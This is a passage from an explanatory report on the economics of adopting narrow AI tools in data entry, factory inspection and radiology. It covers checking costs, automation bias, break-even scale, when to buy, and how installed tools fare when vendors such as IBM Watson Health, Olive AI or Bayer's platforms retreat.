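where the last part is the cost of redoing the work when the check finds an error. Suppose typing a form takes three minutes, the tool costs almost nothing to run and is wrong on 10% of forms, and the check finds every error. Redoing the wrong forms adds 0.3 minutes on average. With a one-minute check, the total is 1.3 minutes. With a check of 2.7 minutes, it is three minutes, and the tool saves nothing. Errors that the check doesn't find cost extra.

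Checking takes a lot of time when the reviewer has to work out the answer again. To confirm that a classifier missed nothing in a CT scan, a radiologist has to look through much the same images as without it. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of more than 20 companies, Armstrong and Shah (2026) warn that time savings from inspection cameras can also be deceptive. An inspector may be faster by eye than the vision program and often has other tasks on the line, so the factory can't remove the inspector entirely. The factory may still want the system because its stored images can help trace defects to their cause.

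Comparing typed values with a scan is usually quicker than typing them. In the Bangladeshi timing test, four operators worked about three times as fast with drafts as without. On full land records, the speedup was 4.7 times for pages that needed only a quick check of the numbers and 1.9 times for the rest. A better confidence score could therefore save time by letting more pages get the quick check, even if the model read them no more accurately.

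### Automating neighboring steps together

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. The firm can also give several consecutive steps to AI and have the worker check only the result of the last one. If that result is wrong, the AI tries again and the worker checks again.

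Their example has three steps, with costs in units of a worker's time:

| Step | Cost by hand | Cost of one AI attempt, with check | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected cost with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, steps 1 and 2 take less work by hand and step 3 takes less with AI, for a total of 35.4 units. If AI does all three, an attempt succeeds only about 26% of the time, but each attempt takes only the 4 units needed to check step 3, so the expected total is 15.6. Giving AI step 2 reduces the total even though AI usually gets that step wrong, because having a person do it would mean separately doing or checking step 1, which takes a lot of work.

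This assumes, generously, that checking the final result reveals any earlier failure and takes no longer than checking the last step alone. A clerk who looks only at the finished payment may not notice that the software read the wrong order number two steps earlier.

Some evidence suggests that firms do work this way. Demirer and colleagues used data on US occupations and on use of Claude to compare tasks within groups of similar occupations or activities. A task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task next to it was too. In a separate set of documented business processes, AI did less where the steps suited to it were scattered. The researchers found no clear effect of scattering in the occupational data, and none of these results shows cause and effect. Runs of consecutive AI steps are still short, averaging about 1.5 steps in the occupational data.

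In the model, gains in reliability may save a firm little until they make it worthwhile to give the tool a longer run of steps. After that, each further gain saves more. If AI progress stopped before then, the firm would miss these larger savings, and the small savings it had seen so far would be a poor guide to their size.

### Why reviewers come to trust a tool too much

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. A reviewer with this bias may accept a wrong answer from the tool or miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from computer systems made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely.

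Part of the reason is that checking takes effort and rarely finds an error. In Bangladesh, only 19 of the 2,702 index pages that passed the 0.99 threshold were wrong, so a reviewer would see about 140 correct pages for every faulty one. Munim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers stop checking properly after months of this work.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 people on a task close to data entry. Participants saw a table from a company report and a figure that AI had supposedly copied from it, and had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors. People caught 82% of misread digits and 77% of values from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules about which values counted. They rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct value for each one they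 rejected. A small bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, and people with less favorable views of AI did better. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, far more than a good tool would produce, so people could well catch a smaller share of errors in real work.

Over-trust also increases the number of missed defects in the factory example. Only two defective parts pass if people recognize all 98 flagged ones, but about 12 pass if they approve a tenth of those.

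Asking people to decide before they see the tool's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But they then have to do the task by hand, which uses up most of the time the tool would save. It takes less time to do this for only a random sample, or to slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers correct. Armstrong and Shah point to the random extra screenings in airport security as a model.

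### Signs of a bad choice

A review queue that keeps growing suggests that the threshold sends too many cases to people, or that the tool produces more than they can check. Managers may respond by checking less. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which software can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% gets done. If the volume doubled with the same staff, the share checked would fall to 40%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this pressure will grow because the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of verifying the result.

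Overridden alarms are harder to interpret. In the factory example, five out of six alarms are false, and inspectors should override those. It is a problem if they override nearly all alarms or do so without looking, and this is a risk because false alarms are a common reason people stop using a tool. A supervisor can have a second person re-examine a sample of the overridden parts for real defects.

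Complaints from suppliers who received the wrong amount, or customers who return a batch, come last and usually cost the most. A random audit of the invoices that no one handled should find such errors sooner. Random audits work badly for rare defects, however. If the tool passed 9,407 parts and two were defective, an audit of 500 would miss both about 90% of the time, so the factory would learn more by sending known defective parts down the line.

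## Working out whether automation pays

A tool that stays within the employer's error limit is still a bad purchase if it costs more than the labor it saves. Engineers have to build a custom inspection system, and their work costs about the same for a small factory as for a large one. Whether automation pays therefore depends largely on how much of the same work the employer has.

### Costs and wages over five years

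*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the cost of workers and computer vision for 414 tasks in US businesses outside farming, including checking products at the end of an assembly line and analyzing X-rays. For each task, it estimates whether a system as accurate as a barely adequate worker would cost less than the worker over its assumed five-year life. The Brookings figures on exposure come from the paper's model.

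A system has engineering, training and running costs. Engineering costs $1,765,000 for a six-month project to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, whatever the task. The cost of training depends on the required accuracy, because a more accurate system needs more labeled images and computing. Engineers also have to retrain the system about once a year, since its accuracy drops as conditions change. The running cost depends on the amount of work and is tiny. At the paper's prices, renting a processor that could classify almost 14,000 images a second costs about $800 for a full working year.

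The savings are the workers' wages and benefits, multiplied by the share of their job that the task takes up. Benefits add about 45% to wages. The model discounts future costs and savings by 5% a year, since the firm could have invested the money elsewhere.

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each. US occupational data suggest that checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6% of a baker's duties. A camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than the system would cost. An industrial bakery might have enough checking to justify the system. The minimum viable scale is the volume of work at which the system costs the same as having workers do it.

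### A break-even calculation

At a discount rate of 5%, saving a dollar a year for five years, starting now, is worth about $4.55 today. To cover its engineering costs alone, a system has to save its setup cost divided by 4.55, plus its yearly cost, every year. For the full system, this is $388,000 plus $243,000, or about $631,000 a year. A worker paid $48,000 costs the employer almost $70,000 with benefits, so the system has to do the work of about nine such workers to break even.

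Svanberg and colleagues also priced a bare-bones system, for cases in which an existing model needs little adapting and the data and computing are free. A small team builds it for $165,000 and maintains it for $122,840 a year. To break even, the system has to save about $159,000 a year, or the work of 2.3 workers.

The same calculation with the median pay of the three occupations, plus 45% for benefits, gives the number of full-time workers whose entire job the system would have to do:

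| US occupation | Full system | Bare-bones system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data entry keyers | 10.5 | 2.7 |
| Quality control inspectors | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| Radiologists | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Radiologists are paid so much that a system would cover its engineering costs by replacing one of them. But a classifier for a single finding does only a small part of a radiologist's job. If it saved 5% of each radiologist's time, the hospital would need about 20 radiologists to break even, not counting the cost of getting a regulator's clearance. A bakery chain whose bakers spend 6% of their time on checking would need about 150 bakers to break even on the full system and 38 on the bare-bones one.

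The food wholesaler's five clerks cost about $300,000 a year with benefits. A full custom system could never pay for itself there, but a bare-bones one would if it took over slightly more than half of their work.

These thresholds are too low for tasks that need high accuracy, because they leave out the cost of images and computing for training.

### One company or a whole industry

Svanberg and colleagues estimate that, with all costs included, 23% of what US businesses pay workers for vision tasks goes to tasks that would be cost-effective to automate. This is about 0.4% of all pay, since vision tasks account for only 1.6% of the total.

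The share is low because the work is spread in small amounts across many firms. The median US employee works in a firm with 500 to 749 employees, where almost none of the vision work is worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. With the bare-bones costs, the overall share rises only to 49%. If a system were twice as valuable to the firm as the worker it replaced, the share would rise from 23% to 30%.

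Sharing systems between firms makes a much bigger difference. If a single system did each task for the whole US economy, automation would save money on 88% of the vision work. Systems that each served one industry group, a fairly narrow category of businesses in official statistics, would provide most of this gain. A vendor could provide such a system and spread the engineering costs over all its customers. Brookings adds the condition that the vendor charges competitive prices. A vendor with no rivals could charge almost as much as the workers cost and keep most of the savings.

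Svanberg and colleagues doubt that vendors will reach this scale soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, even though the occupational data put both in the same task. Companies may refuse to share the images needed for training. Vendors also have to win customers one at a time, and the researchers cite a sales blog reporting that as few as 20% of attempts to sell business software succeed. When they simulated the market served by each system growing 20% a year, much of the work became worth automating within a decade, compared with several decades at 5% growth.

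These obstacles probably matter most in factories. An invoice or a chest X-ray looks much the same everywhere, so a vendor can sell one product to thousands of customers, but a scratch detector trained on one company's faucets is harder to resell. An investment slowdown could therefore hurt small factories in particular, because vendors could lose the funding they need to develop a detector that works on many kinds of parts.

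### Why doing part of the task can be cheapest

In the 2024 model, a system either replaces the worker on a task completely or not at all. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), the firm can choose how accurate a system to build and have people do the rest of the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory spends $400,000 a year on inspection. A system that does 80% of the work costs $200,000 a year and leaves $80,000 of labor, for a total of $280,000. A better system does 95% of the work but costs $300,000 a year and leaves $20,000 of labor, for a total of $320,000. Both cost less than having people do everything, but the less accurate system saves more.

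The last percentage points of accuracy cost the most because each increase in training data, training time or model size helps less than the one before. Li and colleagues fine-tuned vision models in 80 setups and fitted a curve to the results. For a yes-or-no task, such as checking whether a part has a defect, a small setup could replace about 80% of the labor. A setup with four times as much data and 100 times as much training computation could replace 91%.

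To convert accuracy into labor saved, the researchers use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions a person would have to answer to settle the matter. One question is enough to choose between two equally likely answers, while choosing among 500 takes about nine. If a system narrows 500 possible species of animal down to eight, three questions remain, and the system has done six ninths of the work. More precisely, the share of the labor that the system saves is

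(U₀ − U₁) / (U₀ − U₂),

where U₀ is the uncertainty at the start, U₁ is what remains after the system has finished, and U₂ is what remains when a worker does the task to the usual standard. If U₁ is no greater than U₂, nothing is left for a person to do.

Tasks with many possible answers are harder to automate by this measure. With 500 categories, the small setup saved 35% of the labor and the larger one 75%. Airport security screeners mostly sort what they see into a few categories. If the firms in an industry group shared systems, automation would be worth the cost for nearly all of the screeners' vision work, but for less than half of the vision work of zoologists, who may have to tell more than 250 kinds of animal apart. Most factory inspection is probably like the screeners' work, because the categories are often just "good" and "defective." Reading a scan for every possible finding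 is more like the zoologists' work.

Psychology experiments from the 1950s give some support to the idea that labor time is proportional to entropy. The time people took to choose between options rose in proportion to the entropy of the choice. But Li and colleagues also assume that a worker can continue from where the system stopped. Where checking means redoing much of the work, as with a CT scan, the system saves much less time than the formula predicts.

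In the model, when each firm builds its own systems, it pays to automate 10.8% of the work that computer vision could do, again measured by workers' pay. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms automate nothing, so all the savings come from a small number of very large firms. When the firms in an industry group share a system, the 10.8% rises to 96.7%.

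Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often cheapest in the long run and not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this for firms that build their own systems, where partial automation provides more than three quarters of the savings. But if one system serves the whole economy, full automation covers 95.8% of the work and partial automation only about 4%. In this model, people keep part of the work mainly because a highly accurate system costs too much for one firm. They would lose most of that work if vendors could spread the cost over enough customers.

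### Why the two estimates differ

Li and colleagues use largely the same list of tasks as the 2024 paper, and several of the researchers worked on both. Yet the share worth automating within a single firm fell from 23% to 10.8%. Some of the assumptions that changed are:

| Assumption | 2024 estimate | 2026 estimate | Likely effect on the share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required accuracy | Worst error rate a qualified worker could have | Typical error rate of workers | Lowers it |
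| Retraining | Once a year | Six times a year | Lowers it |
| Engineering cost | $1.77 million, plus $243,000 a year | $2.14 million, plus $295,000 a year | Lowers it |
| Degree of automation | All or nothing | Any share of the task | Raises it |

The higher engineering costs alone raise the break-even point from $631,000 to about $767,000 a year, or from nine workers to 11. It isn't clear how much each of the other changes contributes. The fall from 23% to 10.8% mostly shows how sensitive such estimates are to assumptions about what employers need and what systems cost, and doesn't mean that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026.

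The newer estimate is higher than the older one for systems shared across an industry group or the whole economy. This is probably because the cost per customer becomes so small that the stricter assumptions hardly matter, while the option of partial automation adds tasks that would still be too expensive to automate fully.

Both estimates take the required accuracy from online surveys of people who said they knew the job. The 2024 paper averaged nine answers per task and the 2026 paper about ten. Svanberg and colleagues concede that respondents may have only a vague idea of how many mistakes are acceptable, or may include mistakes made in other parts of the job. For 33 tasks they found nobody who knew the work, so they used the average accuracy from the other tasks, 92%. The 2026 paper used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, to estimate how many separate decisions and categories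 each task involves, and five researchers checked the model's answers.

The cost of high accuracy is even less certain. The data behind the 2024 cost curve include no system more than 95% accurate, but about 40% of the tasks require more than that. For those tasks, Svanberg and colleagues extended the curve beyond the data. On their curve, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many images. That figure assumes an exponent of 0.12, which they estimated from past systems. If the true exponent were 0.15, halving the error rate would take only about 100 times as many images. They tried curves from other papers and found no substantial change in their overall result, but the estimate for a particular task that requires 99% accuracy could be far off.

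Neither model includes benefits other than saved labor. A factory might buy a camera system because it can inspect every part instead of a sample, or because it makes a night shift easier to run. For such a buyer, the break-even point is lower than the calculated one.

### Costs in 2026

The engineering costs are badly dated. They come from a single IBM project that used deep learning to forecast demand, not to analyze images. Li and colleagues raised that project's costs by 21.5% to reflect the growth in technical workers' pay from early 2018 to late 2024. So neither paper estimates what it would cost a firm to set up a system in 2026 using a ready-made general-purpose model and a coding agent (an AI system that writes and tests software).

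Such a system could be far cheaper, because almost all of the original $1,765,000 cost is engineers' time. Six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each account for more than 80% of it. If coding agents cut the cost of building the system by 90%, the break-even point would fall from $631,000 to about $282,000 a year, or four workers. Even if building it cost nothing, an employer would need to save $243,000 a year, or 3.5 workers, to cover maintenance. For small employers, cheaper maintenance may therefore matter more than any further fall in the cost of building.

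An employer can use the same rule with current quotes. Suppose a consultant charges $20,000 to adapt a general-purpose model to a factory's parts, upkeep costs $15,000 a year, and the model's provider charges one cent for each of a million images a year. At these invented prices, the system would break even if it replaced about $29,000 of labor a year, less than half the cost of one inspector. The five-baker bakery would still lose money by automating, since its ingredient checks cost only about $21,000 a year even with benefits.

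The need for customization may also have shrunk. In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues thought general models were unlikely to fully displace specialized ones, partly because progress in general models seemed to be slowing. That progress has continued, but their other reason, that some tasks need data AI developers don't have, still holds in part. One manufacturer they studied wanted software to recognize its own parts in customers' photos of broken ones. AI developers probably don't have enough pictures of those parts, so the company still has to supply them.

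The 23% and 10.8% figures are therefore probably too low for a firm that can use a ready-made model in 2026, though it's hard to say by how much without new cost data. A small amount of work still can't justify a large fixed cost, but the fixed cost may now be low enough for many more employers to automate.

### If costs fall more slowly

In another simulation, Svanberg and colleagues let the total cost of a system fall by a fixed percentage every year from 2022. If the cost falls 50% a year, half of the vision work becomes worth automating within individual firms by 2026, but if it falls 10% a year, the share is still under half in 2042. The cost has to keep falling by a steady percentage just for tasks to become worth automating at a roughly constant pace, because each further group of tasks involves less money than the last.

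If a system's cost halves every year, it falls to about 6% of the original price after four years. If the cost fell by 20% a year instead, it would reach that level in about 2034, and at 10% a year, in about 2048. If the model is roughly right, slower cost reductions could delay automation in smaller firms by decades.

Slower progress in AI capabilities wouldn't necessarily make costs fall more slowly. Brookings points out that better performance for the same money can also be seen as the same performance for less, which implies that slower progress means slower cost reductions. But distillation could keep lowering the price of a given level of accuracy even if the best models stopped improving. Whichever cost falls most slowly will also matter more over time. The 2024 paper assumes that computing gets 22% cheaper every year, which hardly helps a firm whose main expense is engineers.

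A slowdown in investment would modestly affect the calculation through the cost of borrowing. Raising the discount rate from 5% to 15% increases the amount the full system has to save each year from about $631,000 to $701,000. The effect would be larger if a company couldn't get a loan at all.

How long the system stays useful matters more than the interest rate. The full system has to save about $1.15 million a year if better products make it obsolete after two years, but only $461,000 a year if it stays useful for ten. Slower progress could make automation more attractive by extending a system's useful life.

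### Buying now or waiting

Firms that expect rapid progress have a reason to delay buying. The economist Nathan Rosenberg made this argument in a 1976 paper, reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), where he calls expectations about future innovation a neglected influence on when firms adopt a technology. Waiting can make sense for a buyer who expects something better soon, even if it may look irrational to someone who assumes the technology will stay the same.

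Suppose a system costs $100,000 and saves $30,000 a year after its running costs. The firm needs the work done for the next five years and can buy the system now, in one year or in two. Leaving interest aside, its net gain over the five years is:

| Price trend | Buy now | Wait one year | Wait two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves every year | $50,000 | $70,000 | $65,000 |
| Falls 10% a year | $50,000 | $30,000 | $9,000 |

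If the price halves each year, waiting a year costs the firm $30,000 in lost savings but cuts the price by $50,000. Waiting a second year would cut the price by only $25,000, so the firm should buy after one year. If the price falls by 10% a year, waiting a year still costs $30,000 but cuts the price by only $10,000, so the firm should buy now. Interest at 5% changes the amounts but not the best choice in either case.

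Some evidence suggests that firms behave like this. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, modelled firms that expect a technology to improve and found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument. David, in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, concludes that government policies that speed up innovation can delay adoption, because early buyers expect their equipment to lose its value sooner. He also warns against assuming that firms that wait are badly managed. For instance, a firm that already owns working equipment may do best to keep it until the equipment's running costs exceed the full cost of the new technology.

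Waiting hurts other buyers as well. David notes that early versions of a technology often have flaws that its makers discover only through customers' experience. If every factory waited for a better defect detector, developers would get little of the feedback they need to build it.

A firm also gives up less by deploying now if the installed system can benefit from later progress. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. A firm that deploys now captures some fraction of the later improvement, depending on how the system is built. If better AI models would double the system's value, a firm that captures 80% of the improvement ends up with 1.8 times the original value, and a firm that captures none stays at the original value. A wholesaler whose subscription includes upgrades therefore has little reason to wait for a better model, while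 a factory whose cameras and software work only with one model has more reason to wait.

If costs fell more slowly, employers for whom a system already pays might therefore buy sooner, while those below the minimum viable scale would have to wait longer for a system they can afford. If many employers are holding off only because they expect something better, purchases could rise at first and then fall below what they would have been with faster progress.

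The first effect depends on employers noticing the slowdown. In the example, a firm that expects the price to halve will wait a year. If the price then falls by only 10%, the firm gains $30,000 instead of $50,000, and it may make the same mistake the next year if it still expects a big price cut.

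## Whether installed tools survive a cutback

A system that needs five years to pay for itself has to keep running that long. If AI investment falls, the people who maintain an installed tool may lose their jobs, though the tool won't suddenly become less accurate. Many of them work for the vendor, or for the developer of the AI model inside the vendor's product, so the organization using the tool has little say in whether they stay.

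### What a tool needs each year

An installed tool needs someone to fix faults, close security holes and keep it connected to the employer's other software. The connection was a problem for a program that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston and IBM announced in 2013 to advise doctors on cancer treatment. The program was based on IBM's Watson AI system, and staff told auditors that its lung cancer recommendations agreed with experts' 90% of the time. But the hospital replaced its electronic records system during the project, and the program didn't work with the new one, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. The hospital had spent more than $62 million by then. The new records system was only part of the trouble, because the auditors also criticized repeated changes in the project's focus.

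A tool also needs retraining when the material it handles stops resembling the examples it learned from, a problem known as drift. A supplier may redesign its invoices, or a hospital may buy a new scanner. The factory tool in the earlier example wrongly flags 5% of good parts. If a new lamp casts different shadows and the rate rises to 15%, the tool flags 1,485 of the 9,900 good parts instead of 495, and inspectors have 990 more parts to recheck. Inspectors would notice the extra work, but a rise in missed defects could go unnoticed for months because nobody looks at the parts that pass.

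How often a tool needs retraining depends on how fast its material changes. An archive of old handwritten records stays the same, so software that reads it well today should read it equally well in ten years. Treatment advice changes quickly. IBM's Watson for Oncology relied on a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to teach it which treatments to recommend. After nearly six years, it covered seven types of cancer. Its lead trainer, Mark Kris, said that guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of a conference presentation, and that the system couldn't change nearly as fast. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* quotes him as saying, "It's been a struggle to update, I'll be honest."

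Many newer tools depend on a general-purpose model that runs on its developer's computers. In data entry, for example, the vendor's software sends each invoice to the model and gets the fields back. If the developer withdraws the model, the vendor has to switch to another. The employer then has to repeat its accuracy test, because a confidence threshold chosen for the old model may let through far more errors with the new one.

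Medical tools also need regulatory upkeep. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires vendors to supply clinical evidence, keep detailed technical documents and monitor their products after sale (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in radiology*). Vendors have to pay for this work even in years when they don't improve the product, whereas vendors of invoice-reading software have no comparable expense.

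The likely effects of losing a vendor, a low price or a model are:

| What the tool needs | Vendor closes | Price rises | Developer withdraws the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A working copy | Local software can continue; the vendor's online service stops | Continues if the employer pays | Stops, unless the employer has its own copy or the vendor switches models |
| Support | Stops, unless another company takes over | Costs more | Continues |
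| Retraining | Stops, unless the employer has the model and the images | Costs more | Starts again with another model |
| Regulatory upkeep | Stops, unless another company takes over | Costs more | The new model needs testing and perhaps a new clearance |

When a vendor closes, its online tools stop working at once, but tools that run locally fail only gradually. A scratch detector on a factory's own computer can keep scoring parts until the camera breaks or the product changes. Local software that has to renew its license over the internet is an exception.

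Users can often absorb a price rise. If reading an invoice costs one cent, the food wholesaler's 10,000 invoices a month cost $1,200 a year. At ten times the price they would cost $12,000, about a fifth of what one clerk costs with benefits, so the wholesaler probably wouldn't go back to typing them. A vendor that pays for the model out of a fixed subscription fee could be hurt more than its customers.

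### Products that outlasted a larger plan

People often say that narrow, practical tools survive when grand AI projects fail, and IBM's retreat from health care is one of the better examples. IBM launched its Watson Health division in 2015, and by 2017 the division employed 7,000 people and was aiming at a market IBM valued at $200 billion. Executives said Watson for Oncology would bring the best cancer care to patients anywhere. More than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it, and hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. Hospitals that didn't connect it to their medical records also had to type in patients' details, which took one nurse in Florida about 90 minutes a week. A Danish hospital found that the system agreed with its doctors only about 33% of the time and decided not to buy it.

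IBM cut back in stages. In 2019 it apparently stopped selling Watson for Drug Discovery to new customers because of poor sales, but The Register (2019) reported that existing customers would keep their support. In 2022 IBM sold Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which turned it into a company called Merative (Francisco Partners, 2022). According to AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, the price was reportedly more than $1 billion, and the buyer promised to keep serving existing clients.

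The sale included Merge, a maker of software for storing and viewing medical images that IBM had bought earlier. Merge is still adding features, and in September 2026 it launched MergeIQ, a set of AI functions for radiology, cardiology and pathology, according to Imaging Technology News' *Merge Launches New AI Layer Powering Intelligence Across Enterprise Imaging Platform* (2026). A hospital that had bought Merge's software for viewing scans kept its product even though Merge changed owners twice in a decade, while MD Anderson, which had paid for the more ambitious program, had to look for another contractor.

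Olive AI is closer to data entry, since its software automated hospital billing and other repetitive office work. Its founder, Sean Lane, said in 2018 that it could "shift $1 trillion in cost to things that matter," which was about a quarter of all US health spending. Investors gave the company a total of $902 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Once high-flying unicorn Olive AI sells two key businesses, winds down operations*. In 2021 Olive said that more than 900 hospitals used its software. Axios' *Local health tech startup Olive overpromises* (2022) found that Olive had delivered only a fraction of the savings it promised.

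Olive cut 450 jobs in July 2022, from a peak of about 1,400. Two health systems gave notice in August and September that they were leaving, and the company put two minor product lines up for sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI company Olive loses 2 health system clients, selling some assets*. By late 2023 Olive could not make its debt payments. It sold its claims clearinghouse and patient access products to Waystar and its software for getting insurers' approval before treatment to Humata Health, and shut down everything else. Both deals closed before Olive ran out of money, according to *Olive AI has sold substantially all of its assets* by Lincoln International, which arranged the sales.

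Customers of the products that Olive sold off could keep using them under a new owner. Customers of the rest had to find a replacement or go back to doing the work by hand. A third group used software that a smaller company, Etyon, had made and Olive resold under its own name. *Inside Olive's Collapse* (Ghose, 2023) reports that when Olive laid off the staff who supported this software, Etyon took over the customers directly, a process that lasted several months. These customers kept their software because its maker was still in business.

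A similar pattern followed the 1987 collapse of the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run AI programs. Symbolics, the leading maker, went bankrupt in 1993, but Digital Equipment kept using XCON, an expert system (a program that applies a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules), to check that customers' computer orders included all the necessary parts. XCON ran on the company's ordinary computers, so the end of Lisp machines hardly affected it. It was expensive to maintain, though, because engineers had to rewrite rules whenever the products changed. Among machine vision companies, Automatix merged with a competitor in 1994, while Cognex, whose first product read characters marked on parts, still sells inspection cameras.

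### Narrow products that disappeared

Merge was a separate business before IBM bought it, and Olive got its prior authorization software by buying Verata Health. Both products were useful without their owners' larger plans, so another company was willing to pay for each.

But a useful product can also fail when its owner's plans fail. IBM bought Explorys, a health data company in Cleveland, in 2015 to help found Watson Health. At the time, Explorys had dozens of customers and possibly the largest collection of clinical data in the United States. Communications of the ACM's *What Happened to Watson Health?* describes how its business case collapsed in a little over three years.

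A wealthy owner does not guarantee survival either. In September 2025 the drug company Bayer confirmed that it would leave the radiology AI platform business. These platforms let a hospital run many developers' tools through one connection. Bayer was closing its own platform, Calantic, after about three years, and ending the services of Blackford, a platform company it had acquired in 2023 that offered more than 150 tools from over 60 developers. Ridley reports in *Major shake-up looms for AI platform sector* that Bayer promised to fulfil existing contracts. The tools still exist, but hospitals will need another way to connect them when those contracts end, unless a new owner takes over Blackford. Umar Ahmed, an analyst at Signify Research, estimated that the two platforms accounted for nearly 10% of all spending on such systems.

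Bayer said it wanted to use its resources in other areas, though it wasn't short of money. Ahmed blamed slow adoption, narrow insurance coverage and the difficulty of connecting the software, while another analyst thought hospitals used the tools too little to justify a 30% platform fee. Hospitals that chose a platform to avoid depending on dozens of small vendors came to depend on one large vendor instead.

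These are all well-known cases, and survivors are easier to find than failures. Merative, for example, has a news page about its products, including Merge and Cúram, a system for social services agencies. A small firm that installed scratch detectors in a dozen factories in 1988 and closed in 1991 would probably have left no trace. Famous failures are also unusual. Reporters wrote about Olive and Watson because so much money was involved.

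Following every product on an old list avoids most of this problem. Antonissen and colleagues tracked 100 radiology AI products from a 2020 review, all certified for sale in Europe. By March 2023, 13 had been discontinued or had dropped off the register the researchers used, and another six had become four larger products. Losing 13% in just under three years is a loss of nearly 5% a year. At that rate, over five years, about 22% of products would disappear, and a hospital with three of them would have a roughly even chance of losing at least one, if the losses are independent. Some products that left the register may still work, so the true rate could be lower. But technology investment was booming for much of the period, and a cutback could raise the rate.

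Published research did not guarantee survival. Antonissen and colleagues had to leave out 19 studies because they were about discontinued products.

Customers also drop tools that are still on sale. *Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands* (van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of Dutch radiology departments. Six departments had stopped using a total of seven AI products, while 68 installations were still in use. The reasons for stopping were a lack of budget and disappointing results. Only 13 of the 33 responding departments had set aside money for AI in the coming year. The survey counted only products on a register in July 2022, so it may have missed some that had already left the market.

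The claim about narrow tools is therefore partly true. A narrow product with paying customers has a fair chance of finding a new owner if its vendor fails, and it is usually easier to maintain than a system meant to advise on all of cancer care. But most of the radiology products that disappeared were probably narrow too, because nearly all products on that market are. Survival seems to depend more on how many customers pay for a product and how much upkeep it needs than on how narrow it is.

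### Open-weight models as a fallback

An employer can keep its own copy of an open-weight model. That copy is unaffected if the developer goes bankrupt or stops offering the model, and the developer can't change it without the employer noticing. Several hosting companies can rent out the same model, so a wholesaler that doesn't want to run its own computers can switch hosts without changing models. This also limits how much any one host can charge.

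Many such models are available in December 2026. The best come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed models. Amazon released Ergo on December 1 as an American alternative. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in October, The Next Web reported. Coding scores are a poor guide to how well a model reads invoices, so the wholesaler would have to test these models on its own documents.

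An office may be allowed to download a model but lack the hardware to run it. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. At one byte each, they need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which requires a rack of expensive processors. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. A small model is often enough for a single type of document, as in the Bangladeshi land records system.

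Factories may need this fallback least, because a small detector usually runs on a computer next to the production line already. If the vendor closes, a factory that has kept its labelled pictures can hire an engineer to train a freely available vision model on them. Hospitals have a harder problem because a downloaded model has no regulatory clearance for finding brain bleeds, so it can't simply replace a cleared classifier. A hospital would have to buy another vendor's product or have its radiologists read the scans without a classifier.

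An open-weight model also replaces only the vendor's model. The wholesaler still needs software to collect the invoices, check them against orders and enter them in the accounts, and this software may be what ties it to its vendor. In CFG's plateau scenario, the large AI companies respond to slower progress by selling office software with ready-made connections, partly to make it harder for customers to leave.

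Restrictions on releases or a fall in investment could reduce the number of new open-weight models, but neither would take away the models that people have already downloaded.

### What a cutback does to suppliers

If AI investment falls, money and engineers could move from ambitious research to practical products. Tighter credit could also put the small vendors that make many of those products out of business. Both happen in CFG's scenario, where large companies concentrate on selling existing models while start-ups lose their funding, and more practical start-ups appear about a year later. The sequence is plausible but invented, so it isn't evidence for either prediction.

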